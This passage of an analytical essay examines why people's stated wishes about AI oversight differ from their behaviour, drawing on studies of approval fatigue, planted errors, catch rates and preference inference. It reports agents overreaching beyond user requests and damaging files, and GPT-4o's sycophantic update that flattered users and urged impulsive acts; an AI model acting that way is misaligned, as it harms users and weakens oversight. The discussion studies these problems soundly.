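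Professionals may be describing their use of AI accurately even though the logs show something different. The company recruited its interviewees through crowdworking platforms, so they are not the people in the logs, and they may use other companies' products. The logs also leave out what people do after the conversation ends. Someone who asks for a finished report and then rewrites half of it has collaborated with the AI, but the log contains only the request.

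Another difference is that the interview percentages count people, while the log percentages count tasks. Suppose six people use AI mainly as a collaborator and have ten conversations each, while four use it mainly to get tasks done and have 15 each. If everyone described their use accurately, 60 percent of the people would report using AI mainly as a collaborator, but they would account for only half of the conversations.

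The interviews contain better evidence of a discrepancy, because it appears within individual accounts. All 125 creative professionals in the sample said they wanted to stay in control of what they made. Many then described moments when the AI had made the creative decisions. One artist estimated that 60 percent of the ideas were the AI's.

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared how people said they used AI with how the same people actually used it. The study recruited 52 Americans who regularly took personal questions to ChatGPT or Claude. Participants first ranked the roles in which they used AI, such as making a decision for them or helping them weigh one up. They then uploaded their chat histories, and a model sorted 140,834 messages into the same roles.

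Only 12 of the 52 people correctly named the role they most often gave the AI. As a group, they ranked having the AI decide third, when it was actually first, and having it help them deliberate second, when it was second to last. Among each person's subjective personal questions, the odds that a message asked for a judgment or decision, rather than help reaching one, rose by about 40 percent a year.

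The participants may have interpreted the roles differently from how the model applied them when sorting their messages, but after seeing the results, 92 percent agreed that the report described their use accurately. Of the 932 people who started the first survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished, so the sample is small and selective. Heavy personal users who are willing to share their chat history may not be typical. But it is not obvious how this selection would make people wrong about themselves, and most of the errors were in the same direction.

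Poll answers about current behavior therefore deserve less trust than answers about wishes. A person who says "I use AI to help me think" may be sincere but mistaken, and may still want that kind of help. When Cheng and colleagues asked how an AI should respond to such questions, 22 of the 52 leaned toward help in reaching their own conclusion, 24 wanted an equal balance, and six leaned toward being told what to do.

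What people say about AI sometimes matches how they use it. Anthropic's June report links survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions. People who delegated a larger share of their tasks were more optimistic about what AI would do for their pay, job security and the meaning of their work. We would expect this if people delegate because they approve of delegating. Anthropic acknowledges that the enthusiasm may come before the delegation. The sample also leaves out infrequent users, who may have tried delegating and disliked it.

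### Fear of driverless cars, and rides in them

Driverless taxis are a popular example of people saying one thing and doing another. In an early 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring organization, 61 percent of US drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and 13 percent said they would trust one. That April, Alphabet reported that its driverless taxi service, Waymo, was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week.

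These numbers are consistent because the riders and the respondents are different people. Even if every ride had carried a different adult, the riders in a given week would have made up about one US adult in a thousand, far fewer than the 13 percent who trusted the technology. In fact, many passengers ride repeatedly, and the service operated in only a few cities. Waymo has expanded since, but ten times as many rides would still involve at most one adult in a hundred.

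The ride count shows there is a market among people who can try the service, but it isn't evidence about the frightened majority, most of whom have never had the chance to refuse a ride. To learn whether experience changes minds, a researcher would have to survey the same people before and after their first trip, and include those who decline to take one.

### Over-reliance and neglect in older automation

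Partially automated cars are in some ways closer to the invoice assistant than driverless taxis are. The car steers and keeps its distance, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan et al., 2021) followed 20 volunteers in Massachusetts, half of them in a Volvo that could keep itself in its lane. After a month, the drivers using that system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone, as at the start. They were also about 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

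The trial was small, and the cars are now several generations old, so the exact ratios mean little today. The direction matches Anthropic's finding that its testers' catch rate fell as they went through more prompts. In both cases, people were supervising, and nearly every check found nothing wrong.

People can also lose some of the skill that supervision requires. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 percent of 648.

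A fall of six percentage points is large for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But nobody randomly assigned patients to the two periods or to examinations without AI. If doctors chose the AI for the patients who worried them, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. The examinations date from 2021 and 2022, and the AI used then is now outdated. But the risk that doctors become worse at finding adenomas themselves does not depend much on the AI's version, so the result is worth testing in a randomized trial rather than dismissing.

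All of this might suggest that people drift toward trusting machines too much. In courts and clinics, they have often gone the other way.

Virginia gives judges a risk score for people convicted of certain nonviolent felonies, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that the score lengthened sentences for defendants with higher scores and shortened them for those with lower scores. But judges often departed from the score, and they appeared to use it less over time. The study found no robust evidence that the changes in sentencing reduced reoffending.

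When judges departed from the score, they were systematically lenient toward young defendants, whom it rates as high-risk because young people reoffend more often. A judge who believes that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old has a reason to depart from the score even if its prediction is perfect. The departures may therefore reflect disagreement about the purpose of sentencing rather than distrust of the score. The score comes from a simple worksheet from the early 2000s, but a better predictor would not settle that disagreement.

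Doctors' responses to medication alerts show that a rate of disagreement reveals little by itself. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined about two million prescriptions, which had set off 157,483 warnings. The warnings came from fixed rules and long predate today's AI. Doctors overrode 52.6 percent of them. Reviewers judged only about half of a sample of these overrides to be appropriate, so doctors were dismissing a good deal of sound advice.

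Doctors overrode 77 percent of allergy warnings and 78 percent of warnings about patients' kidney function. Reviewers judged 92 percent of the allergy overrides to be appropriate, but only 12 percent of the kidney ones. The override rate alone was therefore not enough to determine whether doctors were using good judgment or neglecting warnings they should have followed.

People at work rely on automation too little as well as too much, and sometimes the same person does both on the same day. If an invoice assistant flags a payment as suspicious and the bookkeeper sends it anyway, she may be ignoring a good warning, or she may know that the supplier has just changed banks. The company can tell which only by checking what happened to the money.

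## Finding out why words and behaviour differ

Customers told the invoice company that they wanted the assistant to ask for approval, but then approved almost everything it asked about. At least seven explanations fit those facts, and they call for different changes to the product. If checking isn't worth the customers' time, the company should have the assistant ask less often. If customers think the assistant makes fewer mistakes than it does, the company should show them the error rate. If they want to check but can't tell a good payment from a bad one, the company should redesign the screen.

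| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the behavior concern different objects | Ask about the exact action in the log | The gap shrinks |
| Different people answered and acted | Match each person's answer to that person's log | Individuals mostly do what they said |
| Checking costs more than it is worth | Make checks quicker, or make mistakes costlier to the user | People check more |
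| The user misjudges the system's accuracy | Have users estimate the error rate, then show half of them the real one | Estimates are wrong, and those who see the real rate change their behavior |
| The user wants to check but fails to | Plant harmless errors and watch what users do | People who say they checked miss them |
| The default or the employer decided | Randomly assign the starting setting, and record who can change it | Most people keep whatever they started with |
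| People use AI because others do | Offer to switch it off for one person, then for the whole group | People refuse the first offer and accept the second |

Words and behaviour can differ for several reasons at once, so finding one does not rule out the others. It makes sense to check first whether they concern the same objects and the same people, because these checks take little effort and may show that there is no conflict to explain.

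### The same action and the same people

Even when researchers question and observe the same people, they may be comparing different things. In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) studied eight players of a chess variant in which one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses its move. The players said which role they would prefer with a weaker, equal or stronger partner, then played with an AI and could change roles every turn. Only three behaved as they had said they would, which Nargund and colleagues take as a reason to study revealed preferences rather than stated ones.

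But the players had answered about partners whose strength they knew, and nobody told them how strong the AI was. Most had also hardly ever played the variant. Their answers may have been accurate for the partners they were asked about. The researchers could have checked this by telling them the AI's rating and asking again after a few games.

The invoice company can ask its question inside the product. Just after the bookkeeper approves $90 for the plumber, it could ask her, "Did you want us to check with you about this one?" If she says no, but says yes about a new supplier, then she meant something more specific than "always ask me" when she filled in the questionnaire. Asking in the product also avoids comparing customers who fill in questionnaires with a different group who join trials.

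### What the approval rate leaves out

To test the other causes, the company needs to measure how well people check, which it can't do from the approval rate. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are bad. A perfect reviewer stops those 20 and approves the other 980. Another reviewer pays no attention and rejects 2 percent of actions at random. On average, that reviewer also approves 980, but only 0.4 of the 20 rejected actions are bad (2 percent of the 20 bad ones). Both reviewers have an approval rate of 98 percent, but their catch rates, meaning the share of bad actions they stop, are 100 percent and 2 percent.

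If the company knows how many actions are bad, the approval rate sets an upper limit on the catch rate. A reviewer who approves 97 percent of actions stops three in a hundred. If five in a hundred are bad, the catch rate is at most 60 percent, but it could still be zero.

The company can learn more by auditing the approved actions. In a random sample of 200, an expert would expect to find about four bad actions from the inattentive reviewer and none from the perfect one. When real errors are rare, planting errors is faster than auditing.

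When the company measures the catch rate also matters. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers oversee agents in at least four ways: they set limits in advance, plan jointly with the agent, monitor it as it works and review the result. A programmer who approves a bad edit and deletes it an hour later has still caught it. The company should therefore measure the catch rate for such edits at the end of the work, but for payments it has to measure before the money leaves.

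### When checking costs more than it saves

A check that takes 15 seconds costs $0.25 if the reviewer's time is worth $60 an hour. Suppose 2 percent of actions are bad and checking catches 90 percent of them. Each check then has a 1.8 percent chance of stopping a bad action. If a bad action costs the user L dollars, checking pays when

0.02 × 0.90 × L > $0.25,

which means that L must be more than about $13.90. Below that, a well-informed person who approves everything is saving money. (The sum leaves out the cost of stopping good actions by mistake, which would raise the threshold.)

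The threshold depends heavily on how well people check. Only 13.6 percent of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped the dangerous command. At that catch rate, a 15-second check is worthwhile only when a bad action costs more than about $92. People who know they check badly therefore have a better reason to stop checking than people who check well.

Many users do seem to weigh the risk of automatic approval against the effort of answering prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports involving damage that agents did to people's files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, accepting the risk because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often taking that risk turned out well.

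A long run of approvals may show only that someone was tired. For this reason, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences in *Let the Agent Do It?*, which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. A company can look for fatigue by comparing approvals of the same kind of action early and late in a session. It can also make checking easier, for example by showing the invoice beside the payment, and see whether people start to check.

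None of this covers harm to other people. Suppose a bad action costs the user $5 and a supplier or customer $50. Checking 1,000 actions takes $250 of the user's time and stops 18 bad ones, which saves her $90. If she counts only her own money, she is right to skip the checks. But the checks would also have saved the other people $900, so skipping them leaves everyone together $740 worse off.

Her log would look exactly like that of a user whose mistakes hurt nobody. She may not know about the $50, or she may know and care less about it than the supplier does. A company can find out which by telling one group of users what their mistakes cost others and charging a different group for those losses. If users start checking only when they are charged, they had been letting somebody else bear the losses.

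### When the user is wrong about the system

Suppose the user believes that 0.2 percent of actions are bad, when the true figure is 2 percent. She will think checking is worthwhile only when a bad action would cost more than about $139. If the loss would be between $13.90 and $139, she skips checks she would want to make if she knew the true rate.

Cases like hers have long been a problem for anyone who infers preferences from choices. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that people's choices can come from something other than their preferences. Two prisoners who both refuse to confess because of a moral code behave as if each cared about the other's sentence, although each may care only about their own. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has objected that choices also depend on beliefs. Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, not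 because he prefers death to a life with her. Likewise, a bookkeeper who turns off approvals because she thinks errors are very rare has not shown that she would accept the actual number of errors.

A revealed-preference theorist can reply that people choose among options as they see them. Romeo's choice did reveal that he preferred death to the life he thought he had left. An observer doesn't need introspection to discover what he believed, because people's choices can reveal their beliefs too. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that if someone's choices among gambles meet certain consistency conditions, an observer can use those choices to work out how likely the person thinks each event is and how much they value each outcome relative to the others.

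The company could try a small version of this by offering the bookkeeper a choice of two tickets. The first pays $20 if a randomly chosen payment from last month turns out to be wrong, and the second has a one in 100 chance of paying $20. If she takes the second, she presumably thinks fewer than one payment in 100 is wrong.

In practice, this reply leaves Hausman right about most of what matters to the company, because someone has to offer the tickets and an approval log contains no such gambles. A theorist who only wants to predict whether the bookkeeper will keep approvals off next month can ignore the difference between belief and preference, as long as the bookkeeper's beliefs stay the same. The company can't ignore it if it wants to know what she would choose if she knew the real error rate. The simplest way to find out is to show that rate to a random half of users. If many of them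 turn approvals back on, their old setting was evidence of what they believed about the error rate.

A stated preference can also rest on a false belief. Schaap and Bosse note that some studies of people's aversion to algorithms gave participants no detailed information about the algorithm's accuracy, or gave them more about the human's accuracy. A customer who insists on approving payments may wrongly think the assistant makes a mistake one time in ten. If she relaxes that demand after a month of correct payments, her behavior is better-informed evidence of her preference than what she first said.

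### Experiments that plant errors

Researchers have measured over-reliance by planting mistakes and counting how many people accept them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles in which the tempting answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer to some puzzles and to argue confidently for the tempting answer to others.

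In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. People with it got 71.0 percent right when it was set to be correct and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on about half the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8 percent of the time. Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 percent, although about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical adoption of an AI's answers "cognitive surrender".

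That name is a little harsh for the first experiment. People who have found chatbots reliable have some reason to accept an answer when nothing is at stake, and Shaw and Nave agree that deferring to a more accurate system can be sensible. The behaviour in their third experiment is harder to excuse. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group.

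So participants could do better when they had a reason to. We can't tell whether money or feedback made the difference, because the researchers introduced them together. Money makes checking more worthwhile, and feedback corrects a false belief about the chatbot. A company could separate the two effects by offering money to one group and feedback to another.

Even with both, participants accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Always following the chatbot would have given the right answer about half the time, and the same participants got 64.2 percent right on a puzzle they had to do alone. But those who consulted it may have been the ones who were stuck, so following it was not necessarily a mistake for them.

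I would not apply the 80 percent figure to AI agents. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and the researchers made it give wrong answers far more often than a current system would on such puzzles. An agent's mistake may also be harder to find, since it can be somewhere in a long series of actions rather than in a single answer on the screen. The finding about confidence is more likely to apply to agents, because an experiment with a coding agent had a similar result.

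In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew some Python complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied tests but broke one of the requirements. For example, one program that added up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

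Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more checking than the required tests. But in 23 cases the extra check was too general to be much use, such as rerunning the example or telling the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases, a participant produced a result that exposed the defect, but in five of those the participant did not realize what the result meant.

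People who want to check can therefore fail in two ways. In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user admitted to knowingly skipping checks and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. A reminder might help that person. It would do little for someone who keeps rerunning the same example and needs to know which cases it does not cover.

Some users can't make a useful check because the screen doesn't show them what they need. In 31 of the reports of file damage, the approval prompt was uninformative. A prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. Better displays are an obvious remedy, but a company should also plant errors to test whether users catch them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no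 meaningful effect on their accuracy. A company that measured only customer satisfaction would have judged that redesign a success.

The programming experiment is much closer to real work with agents than the puzzles are, but a company can't assume its own catch rate would be the same. The tasks were short, and one participant said they felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. The share of defects that participants fixed ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. There is also some evidence that people relax quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people. If the pattern is real, catch rates will be lower in ordinary use, where correct work comes between failures far more often.

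The invoice company will have to plant its own errors, such as a duplicate invoice or a changed account number, and make sure its software blocks the payment if the bookkeeper approves one. It should also tell customers that it runs such tests. This will probably make them more alert, so the measured catch rate will be somewhat too high.

The planted error must be something no customer would want. Yan (2026) ran an experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people whose approval was needed for every action blocked 59.6 percent of this overreach.

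But 30 of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome. Only 12 let it read private messages. Yan had asked participants about the same actions beforehand, and what they did matched their earlier answers about 75 percent of the time. Some of the approvals counted as failures were probably what the person wanted.

### Settings that somebody else chose

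Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask". When the agent then asked them about overreach, they approved it two-thirds of the time. These results are consistent, since a person can want to be asked and still want to say yes.

More troublingly, this group blocked only about 40 percent of the overreach, 20 percentage points less than the people who reviewed every action. Both groups saw the same descriptions of the same actions. Yan recruited some later participants only for the group with rules, so the groups may have differed slightly, but most of the gap probably comes from the design. If an observer had seen only one group's log, their conclusion about what people will accept would have depended on which one.

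Defaults can have a similar effect, which a company can measure. Suppose it starts half of its new customers, chosen at random, with approvals on and the other half with approvals off. A month later, approvals are on for 85 percent of the first half and 20 percent of the second. If nobody switches just to be contrary, about 20 percent of customers want approvals enough to turn them on, and about 15 percent dislike them enough to turn them off. The remaining 65 percent keep whichever setting they started with.

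Those 65 percent may have no strong view, may never have opened the menu or may take the default as the company's advice. Making a third group choose a setting before they start would help. Customers who change a default reveal more about their preferences than customers who keep it. Anthropic suggests that part of the rise in automatic approval among experienced Claude Code users may come from people changing the default to match their preference for greater independence.

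If a user's manager has locked the approval setting, the log shows the manager's choice, so the company should leave that account out when it studies what users want. Even when users can change the setting, a bookkeeper with 300 invoices to process by Friday may turn approvals off because of the deadline. The company could check whether people who do this turn approvals back on in quiet weeks.

### Using AI because others do

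Someone can understand a product perfectly, choose it freely and still wish that nobody had it. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 US college students, in which TikTok users were willing to pay an average of $55 for four weeks of access. By the usual standard of revealed preference, TikTok was making them better off.

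The researchers then asked how much the same users would have to be paid to have TikTok switched off for themselves and everyone else on their campus. On average, the users were instead willing to pay $24 for this. When the researchers asked why they used TikTok if they would rather everyone lost it, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

The students' two answers are consistent. Access is worth $55 to a student while everyone else has it, and ending access for the whole campus is worth $24. Daily use provides evidence only about the first value, because no student acting alone can end access for everyone. The published paper, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), reports that the students had real incentives when they gave these answers.

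Something similar could happen with AI agents. A graduate student told Dissanayake and colleagues that others were using AI tools and that "if we do not use AI tools, we will be behind". A programmer might prefer to read every line an agent writes, yet let it run because colleagues who let theirs run finish twice as much. Her log would show growing AI autonomy and no sign of her reluctance.

One remark from one student is weak evidence, however, and the comparison with TikTok is imperfect because much of TikTok's value to a student depends on who else uses it. An invoice assistant saves the bookkeeper the same hour whether or not other firms have one, so for many users there may be no trap. A trap is more likely where people compete for jobs, grades or customers.

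An employer could test for this by asking each programmer how much they would have to be paid to go back to manual approvals for a month, first if they switched alone and then if the whole team switched with them. If they would want a lot to switch alone but would happily switch with the team, they are using automatic approval largely to keep up with their colleagues.

Even then, the programmers' wish would not settle what the rule should be. Students switching off TikTok mostly affects people on the campus, but if a whole trade agrees to work more slowly, customers who were never consulted wait longer and may pay more. Customers also bear the losses when unchecked code fails, though, so they might side with the programmers.

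## Learning what people want from instructions or from choices

The invoice company could let its assistant learn what each customer wants instead of choosing one setting for everybody. The bookkeeper could write a paragraph of instructions, or the assistant could learn from the payments she has approved and rejected. In experiments, past choices predict a person's next choice slightly better than instructions do. It is much less clear that an assistant that predicts the bookkeeper's choices well is good for her.

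### The case for choices

People can often recognize what they want without being able to describe it. Ellis and Huang tested how much this matters. The 267 American adults in their analysis chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a sure payment and a chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them, and could look back at their choices as they wrote. An agent's pick could determine their bonus, so they had a reason to write carefully.

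For each person, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the person's 13 choices, and another received their instructions. The person then chose one option from each of 13 new pairs, and Ellis and Huang counted how many of these choices each copy predicted correctly.

| What the agent received | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of the person's choices on easy questions | 68% |
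| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

As few as two choices did as well as the instructions, provided they came from the harder questions. On the easy questions, one lottery was so clearly better that most people probably chose it, so their choices reveal little about any individual. Most of the bookkeeper's approvals are easy in this sense. The company would learn more by asking her about a few borderline payments, such as a regular supplier's bill that has suddenly doubled.

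The fourth row of the table suggests that people's preferences can be put into words, but people leave too much out. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while the AI's averaged 1,546. A company could therefore have an AI draft instructions from the bookkeeper's choices and let her correct them. The company should test the drafts first, because when the analysis was repeated with GPT-5.4, its instructions predicted no better than the ones people wrote.

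Choices helped most with people whose decisions are hard to summarize. For example, someone might prefer a sure $30 to an 80 percent chance of $40, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $40 to a 25 percent chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, which shouldn't change the person's preference under the standard economic theory of choice under risk. Among subjects who showed no such patterns, choices had no significant advantage over instructions. Each additional pattern lowered accuracy by about four percentage points for the agent with instructions and by less than three for the agent with choices.

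People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Ellis and Huang asked each subject which of the two agents should act for them. Excluding ties, 56 percent picked the one that predicted them better, which is not reliably better than chance. But with only 13 questions, one agent can easily beat the other by luck, so some people who picked the lower-scoring agent may have picked the one that would have served them better in the long run.

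The average advantage of choices is small, about 0.4 of a question per person (three percent of 13 questions). The test also favored choices, because the new questions resembled ones people had already answered. Of the 13 new pairs, two repeated earlier questions with prizes ten times as large, five were slight variations on earlier ones, and six tested the same patterns with new probabilities.

Instructions should be more useful when something new happens. If no supplier has ever asked a bookkeeper for payment in gift cards, there is no record of her choosing whether to pay that way, but she can write "never pay in gift cards". The experiment included no questions like that. The company could run a fairer test by training both versions of its assistant on routine payments and comparing them on a type of request that the customer has never seen.

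### When people misdescribe their own choices

Instructions can be wrong as well as incomplete. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) asked 50 people who regularly handle email at work when they would want an AI to draft a reply. GPT-5 wrote 16 scenarios that varied in the email's urgency, the effort needed to reply, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. Each participant saw 15 pairs of scenarios and picked the email in each pair that they would rather have help with, for 750 comparisons in total. They then ranked the four features by importance.

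Participants ranked urgency first. In their choices, however, urgency had a correlation of about zero with how strongly people wanted help, while effort had a correlation of about 0.6. Lai and colleagues turned each kind of evidence into a simple rule for predicting the choices:

| Rule | Weight on urgency | Weight on effort | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| From people's rankings | 40% | 30% | 57.7% |
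| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| From people's choices | 0% | 55% | 61.3% |

The difference between the first and last rows is 27 comparisons out of 750, and some of it arises because the researchers derived the last rule from the same comparisons they tested it on. They also trained four machine-learning models on the four features and tested them on comparisons held back from training. These models scored between 58.0 and 60.5 percent, so a fair estimate of the advantage is between almost nothing and three points.

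People's mistake was also narrower than the "complete preference inversion" that Lai and colleagues describe. On average, participants put urgency at 2.06 and effort at 2.18 out of 4, where 1 is most important. They gave effort nearly as much importance as urgency, so they mainly overrated urgency. Two plausible reasons are that urgent emails are easier to remember and that needing help with a deadline sounds better than wanting to avoid hard work. Nobody in the study received a draft, so its "choices" are also answers about imagined situations.

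Lai and colleagues conclude that designers should learn from what users do rather than from settings pages. That conclusion is too strong for the invoice assistant. A bookkeeper can misjudge what usually drives her choices and still know that she wants no payment to go to a new supplier without her approval.

In both experiments, an agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts the person's choice, whether or not that choice was good. If the bookkeeper approves 1,000 payments and ten go to fraudsters, an assistant that predicted her perfectly would score 100 percent and approve all ten fraudulent payments. It would have to know which approvals were mistakes to do better than she does, which requires knowing what she was trying to achieve.

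### Opposite goals can produce the same behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone can never settle what a person's goals are. The argument is short:

1. Let π be a person's behavior, meaning what she does in every possible situation. Assume that the observer already knows all of it, so that more data cannot help.
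2. Let R be her goals, written as a score for each action in each situation.
3. Let f be her way of pursuing goals, including her biases and mistakes. It turns goals into behavior, so f(R) = π.
4. Define −f as the way of pursuing goals that always does what f would do with the opposite goals. In symbols, (−f)(R) = f(−R).
5. Then (−f)(−R) = f(R) = π, so someone with the opposite goals who pursues them in the opposite way behaves identically.

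A bookkeeper who pays genuine invoices and rejects fraudulent ones may want to protect the firm and be good at it, or she may want to ruin the firm and be so bad at it that she presses the wrong button every time. Both explanations fit every record the company could ever collect, though nobody would believe the second.

The opposite explanation is not always absurd. In an example from the paper, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated that his hand is probably weaker, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have taken his confidence as a sign that his hand is stronger. Watching her play when she knows his cards would help us tell which, but only if we assume that she uses that knowledge competently.

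Simplicity gives us little reason to prefer the explanation "wants to protect the firm and is good at it" over its opposite, "wants to harm the firm and is bad at it." Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Turning one explanation into the other takes only two minus signs, so the two programs have almost the same length.

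Other bad explanations are among the simplest. One is that the bookkeeper has no goals and just behaves this way. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does, in every case. A program for either needs little more than a description of her behavior. A realistic explanation also has to state which of her approvals were mistakes and how fatigue or haste affects her, which should make it longer. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the bad explanations are nearly as short as any can be, at least in a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that the realistic one is longer and support this with informal arguments.

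A company that treats every approval as a preference assumes that people want to do exactly what they do. On that assumption, for example, a bookkeeper who paid a fraudster would have wanted to pay the fraudster.

To rule out such explanations, the observer has to assume something about what people want or how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and no amount of observation can supply them. Even one modest assumption can narrow the explanations considerably. If the company assumes that people pursue their goals better when they are rested, and the bookkeeper stops more fraudulent payments in the morning than late in the day, then stopping fraud is probably one of her goals. People judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must already share many such assumptions.

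Asking the bookkeeper what she wants does not avoid the problem, because her answer is also behavior. To use it, the company has to assume that she knows what she wants and says so honestly. This assumption is safe when the question is about gift cards but riskier when it is about how much urgency influences her.

The theorem doesn't prevent an assistant from predicting what she will approve next, because all of these explanations fit her behavior equally well. The differences between them matter if the assistant is also supposed to catch her mistakes, because it then needs to know what counts as a mistake.

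### More use and less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how a company that wants to help its users can harm them by inferring what they want from what they do. In the paper's example, a party guest keeps eating potato chips while half hoping that the host will take the bowl away, but the host sees the empty bowl and refills it.

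Kleinberg and colleagues model a user of an online platform as having a deliberate self and an impulsive self. The deliberate self decides whether to visit and wants to leave once the content stops being worth the time. But after each item, the impulsive self has a probability p of moving on to the next one before the deliberate self can intervene. They call p the content's "moreishness".

The deliberate self gets a value v from each item while it is interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Every item also takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. On average, then, the deliberate self wants 1/(1 − q) items, and the impulsive self adds another p/(1 − p), which cost time and bring no benefit. For a user who decides to visit, this gives:

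- items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With v = 3 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | q | p | Items consumed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds the deliberate self's interest for longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Harder to stop | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
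| Too hard to stop | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measured only session length could not distinguish the second row from the third. Use rises from two items to five in both, but the benefit more than doubles in one and falls by three-quarters in the other. If the platform keeps making its content harder to stop, use continues to rise until the benefit reaches zero, and then the user quits. The platform in this model earns nothing from attention and tries only to make its users happy, but it fails because it assumes that people consume more of what is good for them.

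Usage can also rise because a product has become slower at giving people what they want. An assistant that needs six exchanges to correct an invoice will look more popular in a count of messages than one that needs a single exchange.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they had wanted to spend. In the second row, users would say they had wanted all five items. In the third, they would say two, and the platform could work out from the difference of three that p is 0.75. The platform needs both the session length and the survey answer to find p.

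The model also assumes that only the deliberate self's benefit counts, a normative judgment that Kleinberg and colleagues make openly. Someone who enjoys an unplanned evening of videos may disagree, and usage data cannot show who is right.

### Flattery that users like

Flattery may be a chatbot's equivalent of potato chips. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because it had made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

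According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company did not publish a test of how much the ratings contributed on their own.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company relied on the users' reactions and later described this as "the wrong call".

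A thumbs-up is closer to a statement than to a choice, so the episode was not simply a failure of revealed preference. Such trials at OpenAI also track which of two answers people prefer and how much they use the product. All of these measures record immediate reactions. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The trial may have accurately predicted what users would like, but OpenAI mistakenly treated it as evidence that the update was good for them.

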